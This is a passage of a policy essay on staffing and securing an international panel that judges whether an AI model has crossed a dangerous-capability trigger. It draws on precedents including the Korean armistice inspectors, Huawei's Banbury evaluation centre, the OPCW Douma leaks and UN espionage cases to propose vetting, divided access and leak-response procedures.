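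Each side also had reason to see the inspectors as intelligence officers. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations often collected intelligence in South Korea. He had worked for one of the parties, so his account alone is not conclusive. The United States may have gained intelligence too, since an interpreter on the Polish team fled there in September 1953. The commission also brought in many more people than inspection required. Poland and Czechoslovakia sent 300 each because they wanted to run their own supplies and communications, while Sweden sent 75 and Switzerland 96.

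By 1954 the Swedish member, General Paul Mohn, wanted to abolish the commission. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South, and in June all the teams withdrew to the truce village of Panmunjom. In a report to the UN, the Command called the suspension a "remedial step" against a party that had broken the agreement (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). It had also claimed to have cooperated fully with the inspectors, without mentioning the restrictions in the South. A year after suspending inspections, it also suspended the ban on new weapons. The commission continued for decades after its inspections ended, and Czechoslovakia remained a member until 1993 and Poland until 1995, according to Dodis, which publishes Swiss diplomatic documents.

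The Korean case shows a risk of using mixed teams, but it does not prove that they cannot work. A team of four Swedes would have seen the same prepared trains, and a different voting rule would not have helped them obtain the flight log. The even split did cause a separate problem, because it let either side's nominees suppress a report. Team members could watch each other closely, but they had no way to turn what they saw into a finding.

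The trigger panel has six members from third states, so it should be harder to deadlock. That advantage would disappear if each rival nominated three friendly countries and called them neutral, as the two sides did in Korea. It would help to choose the third-state members by lot from a roster that both rivals have already had a chance to challenge. The panel should also have to publish separate findings when its members disagree, so that no member can suppress the evidence by refusing to sign.

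### What a second reader adds

Two readers from different states can catch each other's mistakes and report open misconduct, such as copying a page. If state B's biologist calls a transcript useless, a colleague from a third state can ask her which step would fail, making a false verdict harder to defend. But neither can see what the other is memorising, and if each reader has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, adding the second raises the chance that at least one is disloyal from 2 to almost 4 percent.

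More observers may even reduce vigilance. Sagan has argued that extra guards can make a site less secure. A new guard may betray it, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated these effects in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of them, including the danger that one bad addition defeats the whole system. The simulation shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that data on real guard forces could help answer the question.

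Real cases support the concern. Bunn and Sagan report that guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites. They also describe how two offices of an FBI-led task force each wrongly believed the other was monitoring the emails of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. If four assessors share responsibility for watching a reading room, each could assume that another is doing it, so the agency should name one person responsible for each session.

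The risk added by giving an assessor access also depends on whose secrets she sees. A specialist from state A adds relatively little risk by reading A's elicitation methods, because A already has them, although she could still sell them to someone else. But state B will trust her least. A specialist from B would be the most convincing check on A's claims, but also the most likely to pass the methods to B. An assessor from a third state is usually the best compromise.

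### Four readers and eight questioners

A sensible arrangement would let four assessors read the hazardous records and have the other eight test their reasoning. The four would work in two pairs:

| Records | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts about the pathogen | A biologist from State B | A biologist from a third state |
| Elicitation methods | A machine learning specialist from State A | A machine learning specialist from another third state |

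B would have its own expert reading the transcripts but none reading the elicitation methods, which would be more useful to its laboratories. B may object that A could have used those methods to exaggerate the danger. B's other two assessors could question the readers about this and watch A's company repeat the tests, though they would not see the prompts or training examples.

If each assessor has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of the four is disloyal is still 7.8 percent. But each pair sees only half the material, so the chance that a disloyal assessor sees a given set of records is about 4 percent, and a single disloyal assessor could not reveal both sets.

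Each reader should write down a judgement on every record before discussing it with anyone, so that a confident colleague cannot sway it. For a transcript, the reader would note which steps are correct, what a novice would still be missing and how certain the reader is. Two officials from different states would then remove details that could help someone make a pathogen. The other eight would receive the scores, the grading rules and the edited account.

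The eight could still check whether the readers had applied the same standard throughout, whether the sample of transcripts was fair, and whether the conclusion followed from the scores. But they could not tell whether both biologists had misread a laboratory step or had agreed to lie about one. Mixing in transcripts from a weaker model, as proposed earlier for testing assessors, would give them some evidence about the readers' accuracy.

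All twelve would vote, though the eight who had not read the transcripts would depend heavily on the four who had. If the two biologists disagreed on a decisive transcript, the panel could call in a third from the reserve list. With a fifth reader, the chance that at least one reader is disloyal would rise to 9.6 percent, so the panel should add one only when the disagreement could change the verdict.

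Five other people, one from A, one from B and three from third states, would hold shares of the keys to the encrypted records. Any four of them together could open a record for the assigned readers. Neither rival could block access alone, but the two together could. The shareholders would not read the records, and a separate official would keep the encrypted files, as ICANN keeps its backups apart from the recovery shares. NIST's catalogue of security controls lists dual authorization for protecting audit records, so changing the log of who opened which records should require two people.

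Automated checks might eventually reduce the number of readers further. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states verify together and can use to run checks without exposing the underlying data. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It could confirm that A's company ran the declared tests on the declared model, or that the scores match the transcripts, but a biologist would still have to judge whether the instructions would work.

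## Working in a controlled facility and leaving it

The panel's four readers would work in a controlled facility, a guarded site where assessors read evidence and from which only agreed outputs may leave. They would still remember what they had read when they left. Harack and colleagues, in their 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treat this as the main drawback of using people. An operator cannot wipe an assessor's memory and prove it to both sides, as they could with a computer.

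### One bit from a neutral site

Harack and colleagues would therefore leave as much checking as possible to the shared data centre described earlier. They would still use people while automated tests are immature, and when a result looks wrong or a state disputes it. They doubt that a person could add much to the software's findings on something as large as a training data set, but think people could usefully study smaller items. A sample of transcripts is probably small enough.

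One proposal puts the data centre in a neutral place, where a third country or an international body runs it. Both rivals check its hardware, staff and physical security, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. If speed does not matter, the rivals can cut the site off from outside networks, but this makes it harder to monitor because the monitoring equipment may have to be cut off too.

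Automated tests run inside the site. An assessor may then read particular parts of the evidence, or summary measures, if the state that owns the evidence agrees by electronic vote. She then sends both states a single yes or no, or one bit, for each judgement. Harack and colleagues leave the method of sending it to future work, but suggest that even a flag visible from far outside the building might do.

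The assessor may face restrictions after she finishes. Moderate restrictions would ban her from working for any state or leading AI company for a set number of years. Under extreme restrictions, she would live and work for years at sites with no outside connection, and the state whose secrets she had read would verify her isolation.

Harack and colleagues think the extreme version is probably unworkable in most cases. They would reserve it for a high-stakes dispute that cannot be resolved any other way, when assessors and their state might accept the discomfort to save an important agreement. To reduce the burden, an assessor could read the most sensitive material early in her service and do less sensitive work while her travel is restricted.

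In a trigger dispute, the owner's power to approve each part of the evidence would conflict with two rules proposed earlier: the panel selects its own transcripts, and withheld material counts against the state that withholds it. Those rules should take priority.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Harack and colleagues cite as precedents Huawei and Microsoft, which let governments examine source code in controlled rooms. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, is particularly well documented. It opened in November 2010, when the Chinese company was becoming a major supplier to Britain's telecommunications networks and the British government wanted assurance that its equipment was safe. Specialists there studied code that a company would normally keep secret.

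The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) explains how Huawei and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, divided control of the centre. Huawei owned it, employed its staff and paid all its costs. GCHQ sponsored the staff's security clearances. Staff had to be UK nationals and obtain Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold.

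Huawei and GCHQ also worked together to choose a successor to the centre's director, who had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Huawei drafted a job description, which GCHQ approved. Two GCHQ officials and a Huawei executive interviewed the candidates, and Huawei ratified the choice at its headquarters in Shenzhen.

Vetting made it harder to find staff. Between 2013 and 2014 the centre recruited nine people and lost five, which left it with 25 staff and four vacancies. Some recruits resigned when they had to fill in the vetting questionnaire. Others started work before they were cleared, because the government had a backlog. These uncleared recruits could enter the building only when cleared staff were present, and they did not contribute directly to the centre's security reports.

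### How the board tested the centre's independence

A company that pays its examiners can influence them without giving them orders. In 2014, after a parliamentary committee called for a review of the centre, the government set up an oversight board to watch for such influence. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and British network operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

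Every year the board had the accounting firm Ernst & Young test whether the centre could operate without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products to test and reporting, as well as Huawei's cooperation with it. The board's terms of reference required the auditors to have security clearances and the British government to pay them.

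The first audit found no major concerns but identified three weaknesses. One was that Huawei's British management had been setting the staff's annual bonuses and telling the centre's managers only afterwards. The centre's managers would now also review the bonuses. The HCSEC Oversight Board rated the risk as low, although a bonus is an obvious way to reward a lenient report.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes four further lapses during 2020. Huawei issued the letter that gave the director authority over money and staff, and was late in replacing it when it expired on 20 December. Huawei also fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late, and auditors had reported similar delays in previous years. Progress meetings were missed, and three staff still lacked clearance, one of them after 12 months.

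The board was satisfied that none of this had affected the centre's independence or work in 2020. A panel with 21 days cannot work on something else while it waits for hardware, the way a permanent centre with 39 staff usually can.

The audit did not cover the staff's technical skill, access to the building or the security of its computers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, reviewed their skill separately. A good audit result was therefore evidence that Huawei was not steering the centre, but it did not show that Huawei's code was kept secure there.

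### What the centre found

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board still believed that the centre had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei's equipment (*Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, 2017). In its 2018 report, the board was for the first time unable to give this assurance, and a year later it saw no material progress (Telecoms Tech News, 2019). The 2019 report identified "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. However, the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019).

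Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, interpreted the same findings differently, saying the report showed that Huawei equipment had no backdoors, meaning hidden means of access. But finding no evidence of sabotage in poorly written code does not prove that there is none.

In 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported to it, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. That July, after new American trade restrictions, the government announced that Huawei equipment would have to be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre feared that the restrictions would prevent it and the Banbury staff from giving sufficient assurance about some products.

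A code review could not address some of the government's concerns. The government had labelled Huawei a high-risk supplier partly because of potential links between Chinese companies and the Chinese state, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei*, acknowledges that the centre alone could not mitigate all the risks.

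The government has published none of the board's annual reports since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story attributing that decision to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that Britain's technology department has since said the committee's work has ended and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it. Total Telecom's earlier article *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* described work at Banbury as continuing. Public reports do not make clear whether the centre still operates.

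### A foreign company and a wary government

The Huawei centre is evidence that cleared intermediaries can examine a foreign company's secrets for years and give a wary government useful answers. Its staff publicly embarrassed Huawei while being paid by it, which is stronger evidence of their independence from the company than any audit of their budget. This doesn't show that they were independent of the British government, which controlled their clearances and already had doubts about Huawei.

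As a model for an AI panel, the centre suits dealings between one government and a foreign developer better than a dispute between rival states. Huawei accepted British staff with British clearances because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. China was not a party to the arrangement and did not have to believe the findings. A would probably refuse an arrangement in which its company opened its files only to people B had vetted and B's intelligence agency had the final say.

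Huawei also had to accept that GCHQ, which collects foreign intelligence, might learn about flaws in equipment that other countries used. The audits checked for undue influence by Huawei, but not for misuse of Huawei's code by GCHQ. Two rival states would need to check for both. They would also have to agree on the staff, the delivery deadlines and the final decision before any dispute arose. Britain and Huawei were able to adjust these terms over ten years.

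### A reader's day

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual security controls for outside evaluators. They make the AI developer responsible for every technical control and share most of the others between the developer and the evaluator. In a trigger dispute, that would put A's company in charge of the computers and logs, so the facility's own staff should manage them instead.

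The table follows B's biologist through one day. The right-hand column shows which controls from Hurel and colleagues' list apply at each step. The lockers, searches and notebooks are not on that list.

| Stage | What happens | Controls applied |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | She arrives with the second reader and logs in with a physical key and a passcode | Multifactor authentication, hardware security keys |
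| Devices | She leaves her phone, watch and bag in a locker, and reads on a computer that cannot copy, print or send files | No-export environment, data-loss prevention |
| Records | The computer opens only the transcripts assigned to her that day | Least privilege, need-to-know approval |
| Notes | She writes in a numbered notebook that never leaves the building | Secure storage and retention, data destruction |
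| Queries | She questions the model through a connection set up for the panel's task, and an official looks for questions outside that task | Connections limited to the task, review of query patterns |
| Logs | The system records what she opens and asks, and a second official reviews the record that evening | Session logging and review |
| Exit | Guards search her, and she returns her key and notebook and reports anything unusual | Incident notification |
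| Expiry | Her login stops working each evening, and staff close her account when the panel reports | Automatic expiry, offboarding checklist |

Hurel and colleagues would have the developer review the evaluator's queries, since it has good reason to look for an evaluator trying to copy its model. But A's company could learn about B's research from the biologist's questions, so an official from a third state should read them instead. The official would tell the company only about a suspected attempt to steal its secrets, without passing on the questions.

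Destroying the readers' notebooks when the panel finishes would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would remove the best record of how they reached their judgement. The facility could instead seal the notebooks until the deadline for challenging the verdict has passed, and then destroy them.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend that evaluators tell the developer about any dangerous dual-use capability within a fixed number of hours. A reader might discover that a model submitted for its biological abilities can also attack power stations. If she told only A's company, it could fix or hide the problem before B heard of it. She should instead tell the facility's duty official, who would notify the panel and the company at the same time.

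### Why one bit is too little

A yes-or-no answer suits narrow questions, such as whether the model at the facility has the same digital fingerprint as the one A declared. It reveals almost nothing else, and neither government can argue about the wording. But it is a poor format for the panel's verdict, because it cannot distinguish between "crossed", "not crossed" and "undecided", and it gives nobody a way to find an honest mistake.

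If the Huawei findings had been reduced to a single yes or no on whether the equipment was safe, ministers would not have learned that the board blamed bad engineering and not Chinese sabotage. A government might respond to bad engineering by demanding repairs and to sabotage by removing the equipment.

A full written explanation can reveal too much. To justify a finding that the model helped a novice, a biologist may want to describe the step the model corrected, which is the information the facility exists to protect. A disloyal assessor could also hide a message in her choice of words, even in prose that looks harmless.

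A form with fixed questions would be a sensible compromise. The two states would agree on the questions and the possible answers before any dispute, and no answer would describe a laboratory step. For biological evidence, the form could ask:

- How many of the sampled transcripts contain complete and correct instructions: none, under a tenth, up to half, or more?
- Could a novice follow them without expert help: no, probably not, probably, or yes?
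- Did the capability appear with ordinary prompts, special prompts, further training, or not at all?
- When the company repeated the tests in front of assessors, did the results match fully, mostly, partly or not at all?

If the form had ten questions with four possible answers each, readers could complete it in 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways. A disloyal reader could agree with her government beforehand on what each combination means, and then use the form to send any six-digit number. Harack and colleagues describe a similar danger with computers, where a state might hide data in the last digits of numbers or in file timestamps.

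Using two readers can make this trick much harder. Each would complete the form alone, and the facility would release only the answers they agreed on, marking every other question "no agreement". A disloyal reader could then choose only whether each answer matched her colleague's, so she could send at most 1,024 different messages (2^10), even if she could predict all her colleague's answers. She would also have to disagree in ways odd enough that someone might ask why. Releasing every form at a fixed hour would stop her from using the time of release to send a message.

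The readers' full reasons would stay inside the facility, along with the edited account that the other eight assessors use. If a government challenged the verdict, a second panel could read them there. Governments would still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence, but they would know which ones and could ask for a review of a particular answer.

These limits protect the evidence only while the reader is inside. If she spends each evening in a hotel with her phone, she can tell someone what she read without hiding it in code. The four readers could live at the site for the panel's 21 days, with staff from third states monitoring their calls home. This would be intrusive but brief, and candidates could decide in advance whether to accept it. It would not stop a reader from disclosing the evidence after she leaves.

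### After the panel

A ban on certain jobs makes it harder for a former assessor to profit from what she has read. It also prevents unintentional misuse, because a machine learning specialist who returned to a laboratory would struggle to forget a better way of getting results from a model. But a ban does not stop a former assessor from talking to an old colleague, so it offers much less protection against someone who already works for a government.

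The length of a ban should depend on how long the secret stays useful. If AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, as an earlier estimate suggests, a two-year ban on working for competing developers might be enough for someone who has read A's elicitation methods. The permanent secrecy agreement proposed earlier makes more sense for the biologists, since no agency could reasonably bar them from biology for life.

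The moderate ban that Harack and colleagues suggest would also deter some of the panel's best candidates. It covers every state employer, which is too broad for the reasons given earlier. If a third of the 17 available specialists in the earlier roster example refused to serve on those terms, about 11 would remain for 12 seats. The agency should instead name the jobs that would put the secret at risk, such as work on elicitation at a competing developer or in a military laboratory.

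Compensating people for lost work could cost far more than the panel. An AI engineer earning $500,000 a year could lose $1 million during a two-year ban. Paying her the difference between her old salary and what she earns in a permitted job would be expensive, but only the two people who read the elicitation methods would need this ban.

Years of isolation would be much harder to justify. In the proposal by Harack and colleagues, the state that owns the secrets verifies the place where the assessor lives, so A's officials could be checking the home of a scientist from B for years. Her own government might accept this when she does not, and a government that controls her career could pressure her into agreeing. If she changed her mind in the second year, someone would have to release her or imprison her, although she had committed no offence.

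An assessor should know every restriction before she opens the first record, including how long it will last, what she will be paid and who can release her early. The agency should not be able to extend a restriction later because a transcript turned out to be more dangerous than expected. If it is unclear whether the restrictions cover a job offer, a small committee from third states could decide within a few weeks whether the job would put secret information at risk.

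## Detecting a breach and responding to it

Vetting, divided access and a guarded reading room make a breach less likely, but the agency also needs a way to detect one. It would then have to respond within the panel's 21 days, without letting a state stop the panel's work by falsely claiming a breach.

### Monitoring people after they are cleared

The United States used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. In the early 2020s it began to replace this with continuous vetting, which combines automated record checks, information from the person's own agency, and investigations prompted by an event or a date. Defense One (2025) reported that the government had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by Jones for a recruitment site, reports that agencies scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the first three months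 of 2025 and 100 in the same months of 2026. Clearance holders must still self-report matters such as foreign contacts.

In late 2025 the system produced about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. An alert gives a reviewer new information to consider and doesn't mean the person has done anything wrong. Jones notes that this rate includes staff in less sensitive posts, who get fewer checks, so the rate for clearance holders alone could be higher. By her reading of government charts, alerts peaked at about 125,000 in the summer of 2025 and then fell to roughly 50,000 a quarter. The government has not explained the drop.

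Following up the alerts has been difficult. The number of alert cases awaiting resolution rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors from changing jobs, and that officials have struggled to reach some of the people concerned. The council expects to move clearance holders to a more complete version of the system in fiscal year 2028.

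These figures show that continuous vetting turns up information the government did not have, but they do not measure how well it catches spies, because the council counts alerts and processing times, not betrayals. At the American rate, a roster of 60 experts would produce about three alerts a year, but the chance of any alert among twelve assessors in 21 days would be about 3 percent. Record checks would therefore be most useful between disputes, and the panel would have to rely on access logs and supervision while it is working.

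An international agency could lawfully copy much of this system if its contracts and treaty provided for it:

| Type of monitoring | What the agency could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Require staff to report new foreign contacts, debts, arrests and job offers | A spy will leave out the important ones |
| Finances | Ask for bank statements and credit reports, with written consent | It cannot find an undeclared account |
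| Travel | Require notice of private trips and inspect passports | It cannot search border records |
| Access logs | Record every file opened on its own computers | A log does not show what a reader remembers |
| Police and intelligence records | Rely on a treaty duty for states to report convictions and serious suspicions | A state can protect its own agent |

The agency would need each state's permission to connect its computers to that state's police or intelligence databases. Banks and credit agencies would also have to follow their own countries' privacy laws, so a candidate's consent might not be enough everywhere.

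Access logs work best when each person has a short list of permitted records. Rainer Rupp, the East German spy at NATO, took out 1,737 documents over about 12 years. That is roughly three a week, which could have looked like ordinary work. On the trigger panel, a biologist who tried to open a file on elicitation methods would stand out immediately. A good log could also protect an innocent assessor by showing that she had never opened the record that leaked.

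### The Douma documents

Some people break secrecy rules because they believe their organisation has reached a false conclusion. The OPCW faced this problem after it investigated a suspected chemical attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, near Damascus, where dozens of people died. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

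In May 2019 a group of British academics published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. He thought two gas cylinders at the scene were more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had staged the attack. In October another former inspector, Brendan Whelan, told an invited panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated evidence. WikiLeaks later published an email and five other documents, four of which concerned the drafting of the interim report, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*.

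The OPCW had opened an inquiry in July. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, told member states that she had led it with help from two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson and Whelan Inspectors A and B. It found that Henderson had given the drive to university professors who were helping him, although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. The drive contained material at the OPCW's highest level of secrecy. Whelan had discussed similarly sensitive information with staff after he left in August 2018.

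The inquiry called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated" but lacked the evidence to find that either man had given Henderson's assessment to the website. The OPCW says both men refused to cooperate. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* notes that a Russian letter of 26 April 2019, sent 17 days before the assessment appeared online, contains sentences very similar to Henderson's. Russia may therefore already have had a copy, but the resemblance does not show who supplied it.

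Both inspectors denied leaking the assessment, according to Aaron Mate, a journalist who supports them. In letters to the OPCW's head, they cited their long service and asked for a scientific review of the findings they believed managers had suppressed. Whelan wrote that "something had gone wrong inside the OPCW". Henderson told a UN meeting in January 2020 that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard (United Nations, 2020).

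Henderson and Whelan wrote their letters in reply to the inquiry report, which states that Henderson was never a member of the Douma mission and that Whelan agreed in writing to the interim report. The inquiry report also states that most of the analysis took place after both men had stopped working on the case. In 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed the attack on at least one Syrian air force helicopter.

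The disciplinary case lasted much longer than the inquiry. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is highly critical of Whelan, reports that the International Labour Organization's tribunal awarded him 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process. Whelan (2026) says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against him. The ruling concerned the disciplinary procedure and did not decide what happened in Douma.

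The OPCW made its inquiry harder to trust by mixing the breach of secrecy with the scientific dispute. The organisation called the breaches serious partly because critics had used Henderson's document to question its competence, and its head told member states that the inspectors' conclusions were wrong. Investigators can establish who leaked a document without deciding whether its conclusions are correct. An AI agency should have one group investigate the disclosure and a separate group of scientists review the disputed finding. Publishing separate findings when assessors disagree, as proposed earlier, would also give a dissenter less reason to leak.

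### Iran's complaints about the IAEA

In the Douma case, investigators could trace a USB drive to one man. Iran's complaints about the IAEA are harder to test because the public evidence does not establish who disclosed what.

Iran formally complained in September 2005 that confidential reports about its nuclear programme reached Western media before the IAEA's Board of Governors met. It repeated that charge in a 2021 letter, which the IAEA published, and also claimed that the reports give too much detail, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams, and that former officials have disclosed secrets. The letter names a former head of the safeguards department but does not describe what he disclosed.

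The letter blames early leaks partly on GovAtom, the website through which member states receive the reports. Iran says that more than 1,000 people can use it, including some who no longer work at their countries' diplomatic missions. Iran made 13 proposals, including an investigation of former officials' access, a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality, and a rule that the IAEA publish reports on Iran only with Iran's consent.

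Iran made a more serious allegation in September 2026. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, reports the country's claim that earlier breaches exposed information that saboteurs later used against Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's summary names no document or leaker. To prove the claim, Iran would have to show what leaked, who received it and how it helped the attackers.

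The IAEA circulated the 2021 letter to its members at Iran's request, without attaching a reply to the allegations. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that the agency's reports were not the basis for attacks on Iran, but he was speaking for himself and did not discuss leaks.

The complaint about early press access is plausible because many people can read the reports. If each of 1,000 users had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a given report, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. With four reports a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 33 percent. But a leak would not show that an inspector had betrayed Iran, since it might come from a diplomat. Iran's proposed remedy, a right to consent to publication, would also let it keep unwelcome findings from the public.

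The trigger panel could give each government a slightly differently worded copy of the verdict. If someone published a whole copy, the agency could tell which government had received it. This would not work if the leaker only paraphrased the text, and a spy could steal another government's copy to put the blame on it. The agency should therefore treat a match as a reason to open an inquiry, not as proof of who leaked the verdict.

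### Enger and Chernyayev

In August 1977 a US Navy officer, Arthur Lindberg, took a cruise from New York to Bermuda on a Soviet ship. He was working with American investigators when he passed a Soviet officer a note offering to sell information. Soviet agents then gave him instructions by telephone and told him where to leave documents and collect money. NISCOM's *Espionage* (1989), a US Navy publication, describes how investigators watched these places and identified the agents. On 20 May 1978 the FBI arrested three Soviet citizens.

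One of them, Vladimir Zinyakin, worked at the Soviet mission to the UN and had diplomatic immunity, so the United States expelled him. The other two, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, were UN employees. Enger worked in the department that served the Security Council, and Chernyayev worked on staff training and examinations. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiring to obtain and pass on defence information, including a confidential report on an anti-submarine system.

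The Soviet ambassador claimed diplomatic immunity for both men because Moscow had given them the rank of second secretary. Judge Lacey (1978) rejected the claim in *United States v. Enger*, finding that this rank did not make them diplomats in the United States, which had accepted them only as UN employees.

UN employees have functional immunity, which protects them from national courts only for acts that are part of their official duties. American law also allows the UN to waive this immunity. The UN did not need to waive it for Enger and Chernyayev, because espionage was not part of either man's job. American courts had reached similar conclusions about UN employees in *United States v. Coplon* (S.D.N.Y. 1949) and *United States v. Egorov* (E.D.N.Y. 1963). The UN put both men on special leave with full pay while the case continued.

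Functional immunity would protect an assessor on the trigger panel from prosecution for what she wrote in her verdict or asked the model during a test, but not for selling a transcript. It would be less clear whether immunity applied if, for example, she described a dangerous step to a colleague who was not allowed to hear it. She might say that she was doing her job, while prosecutors called it a leak. The agency should state promptly whether the act was official. If it was, the agency should waive immunity only when this would not put pressure on the panel's verdict. A waiver would make little difference once a spy had gone home to the government she worked for.

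### The car park in The Hague

Vetting and immunity rules concern people inside an organisation, but a state can also attack from outside. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wifi from a car park beside its headquarters. Even perfect vetting of OPCW staff would not have stopped this attempt, and Al-Bab reports that the OPCW's head said it was not the first.

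The day after the car park incident, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report from the investigation into the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain. The laboratory had found traces of a chemical called BZ, and Lavrov suggested that this had poisoned the Skripals. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory.

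The panel could set a similar trap by putting a unique invented detail in each of the harmless transcripts from a weaker model. If one of those details appeared elsewhere, the agency would know that someone had obtained the file. It would still have to find out whether that was an assessor, an official, a hacker or someone at A's company, so it should not assume the last reader was responsible.

### The first hours and days

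Suppose that on the ninth day of the dispute, part of a pathogen transcript appears on a website. Two biologists have read it, two officials have edited the account for the other assessors, and staff at A's company have copies. The agency should follow a fixed order:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend access to the affected records | The facility's duty official | One hour |
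| 2. Copy and seal the logs | Two officials from different states | Six hours |
| 3. Tell the owner of the information | The head of the agency | 24 hours |
| 4. Investigate | Investigators from A, B and a third state | First findings within five days |
| 5. Decide on immunity, if a court asks | The head of the agency, advised by a third-state committee | Two days after the request |
| 6. Retest the finding without the suspect's work | The second reader and a substitute | Five days, starting when the substitute arrives |

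The duty official should first close the transcript to everyone, because nobody yet knows who leaked it. If the evidence points to one reader, the others can resume work. The suspended reader should keep her pay, as Enger and Chernyayev did, and the committee should review the suspension within two days. A suspension should be based on leaked text, an unexplained log entry or a witness whom the committee can question.

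The agency must preserve the logs before it tells the owner about the breach, because the owner might be the source of the leak. If A's company learned of the breach first, a guilty employee could delete evidence. Officials should also preserve door records, video and the readers' sealed notebooks. When they notify the company, they should ask it to keep its own logs.

The agency should tell the owner of leaked evidence what leaked and when, but withhold the suspect's name until investigators have tested the evidence against that person. A company may need to change passwords or fix software vulnerable to a leaked exploit. If an intelligence report leaked, the government that supplied it may have only hours to move an informant to safety. The agency should also warn other governments if the leaked material could help someone make a weapon.

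Neither rival would trust an inquiry run by the other, so investigators from A, B and a third state could examine the logs together and publish any disagreement. Nobody who approved the suspect's vetting should be an investigator, because they would have a reason to defend that decision. Whelan's successful appeal is a reason to let her see the accusation and reply, even in a hurried inquiry. If part of the evidence was secret, the investigators could give her a summary. They could continue investigating after the panel had reported.

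**Deciding on immunity.** This decision could be urgent if the host country wants to arrest the suspect. The agency should not protect her from prosecution for selling a transcript, but the host should have to tell the committee what evidence it has. An arrest should not suspend the panel's work. Otherwise a host allied to one of the rivals could halt work on a dispute by detaining a single assessor.

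**Retesting the finding.** Someone can leak evidence without giving a false judgement, or the reverse, so the panel should check the suspect's work without assuming that it was wrong. A substitute biologist would read the same transcripts and write down her judgement before seeing anyone else's. The panel would then vote with her in the suspect's place.

If the result did not change, the leak would be no reason to reject the verdict. If it did change, the panel would need to explain which judgements caused the change. Using the substitute would raise the risk of another leak because a third biologist would have read the transcripts.

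### Accusing an honest assessor

A state that expects to lose could use this procedure to delay the verdict. Suppose B learns on the seventeenth day that the third-state biologist believes the model has crossed the trigger. B tells the agency that the biologist has met an intelligence officer from A, but refuses to reveal its source. If the agency suspended her and waited for a full inquiry, the panel might miss its deadline by months, since the OPCW's Douma inquiry took from July 2019 to February 2020. Without a substitute, B's own biologist would also be the only panel member left who had read the transcripts.

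False accusations could also change the result of a vote. The table uses the earlier assumptions that a finding requires eight votes and that each honest assessor judges correctly 80 percent of the time.

| Honest assessors suspended without replacement | Chance of finding a real crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| One | 84% |
| Two | 68% |
| Three | 44% |

Removing three honest assessors would therefore help B as much as ordering three of its own to vote against the finding. Replacing each suspended assessor would keep the panel at full size. Lowering the number of votes needed would be a poor solution, because a state could then make a finding easier to reach by accusing the sceptics.

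The agency should have a substitute ready for each of the four readers. The substitutes would live at the facility from the first day and learn the grading rules, but would not read hazardous records unless they had to take over from a reader. As with other replacements, each should come from the same group of countries as the reader she might replace.

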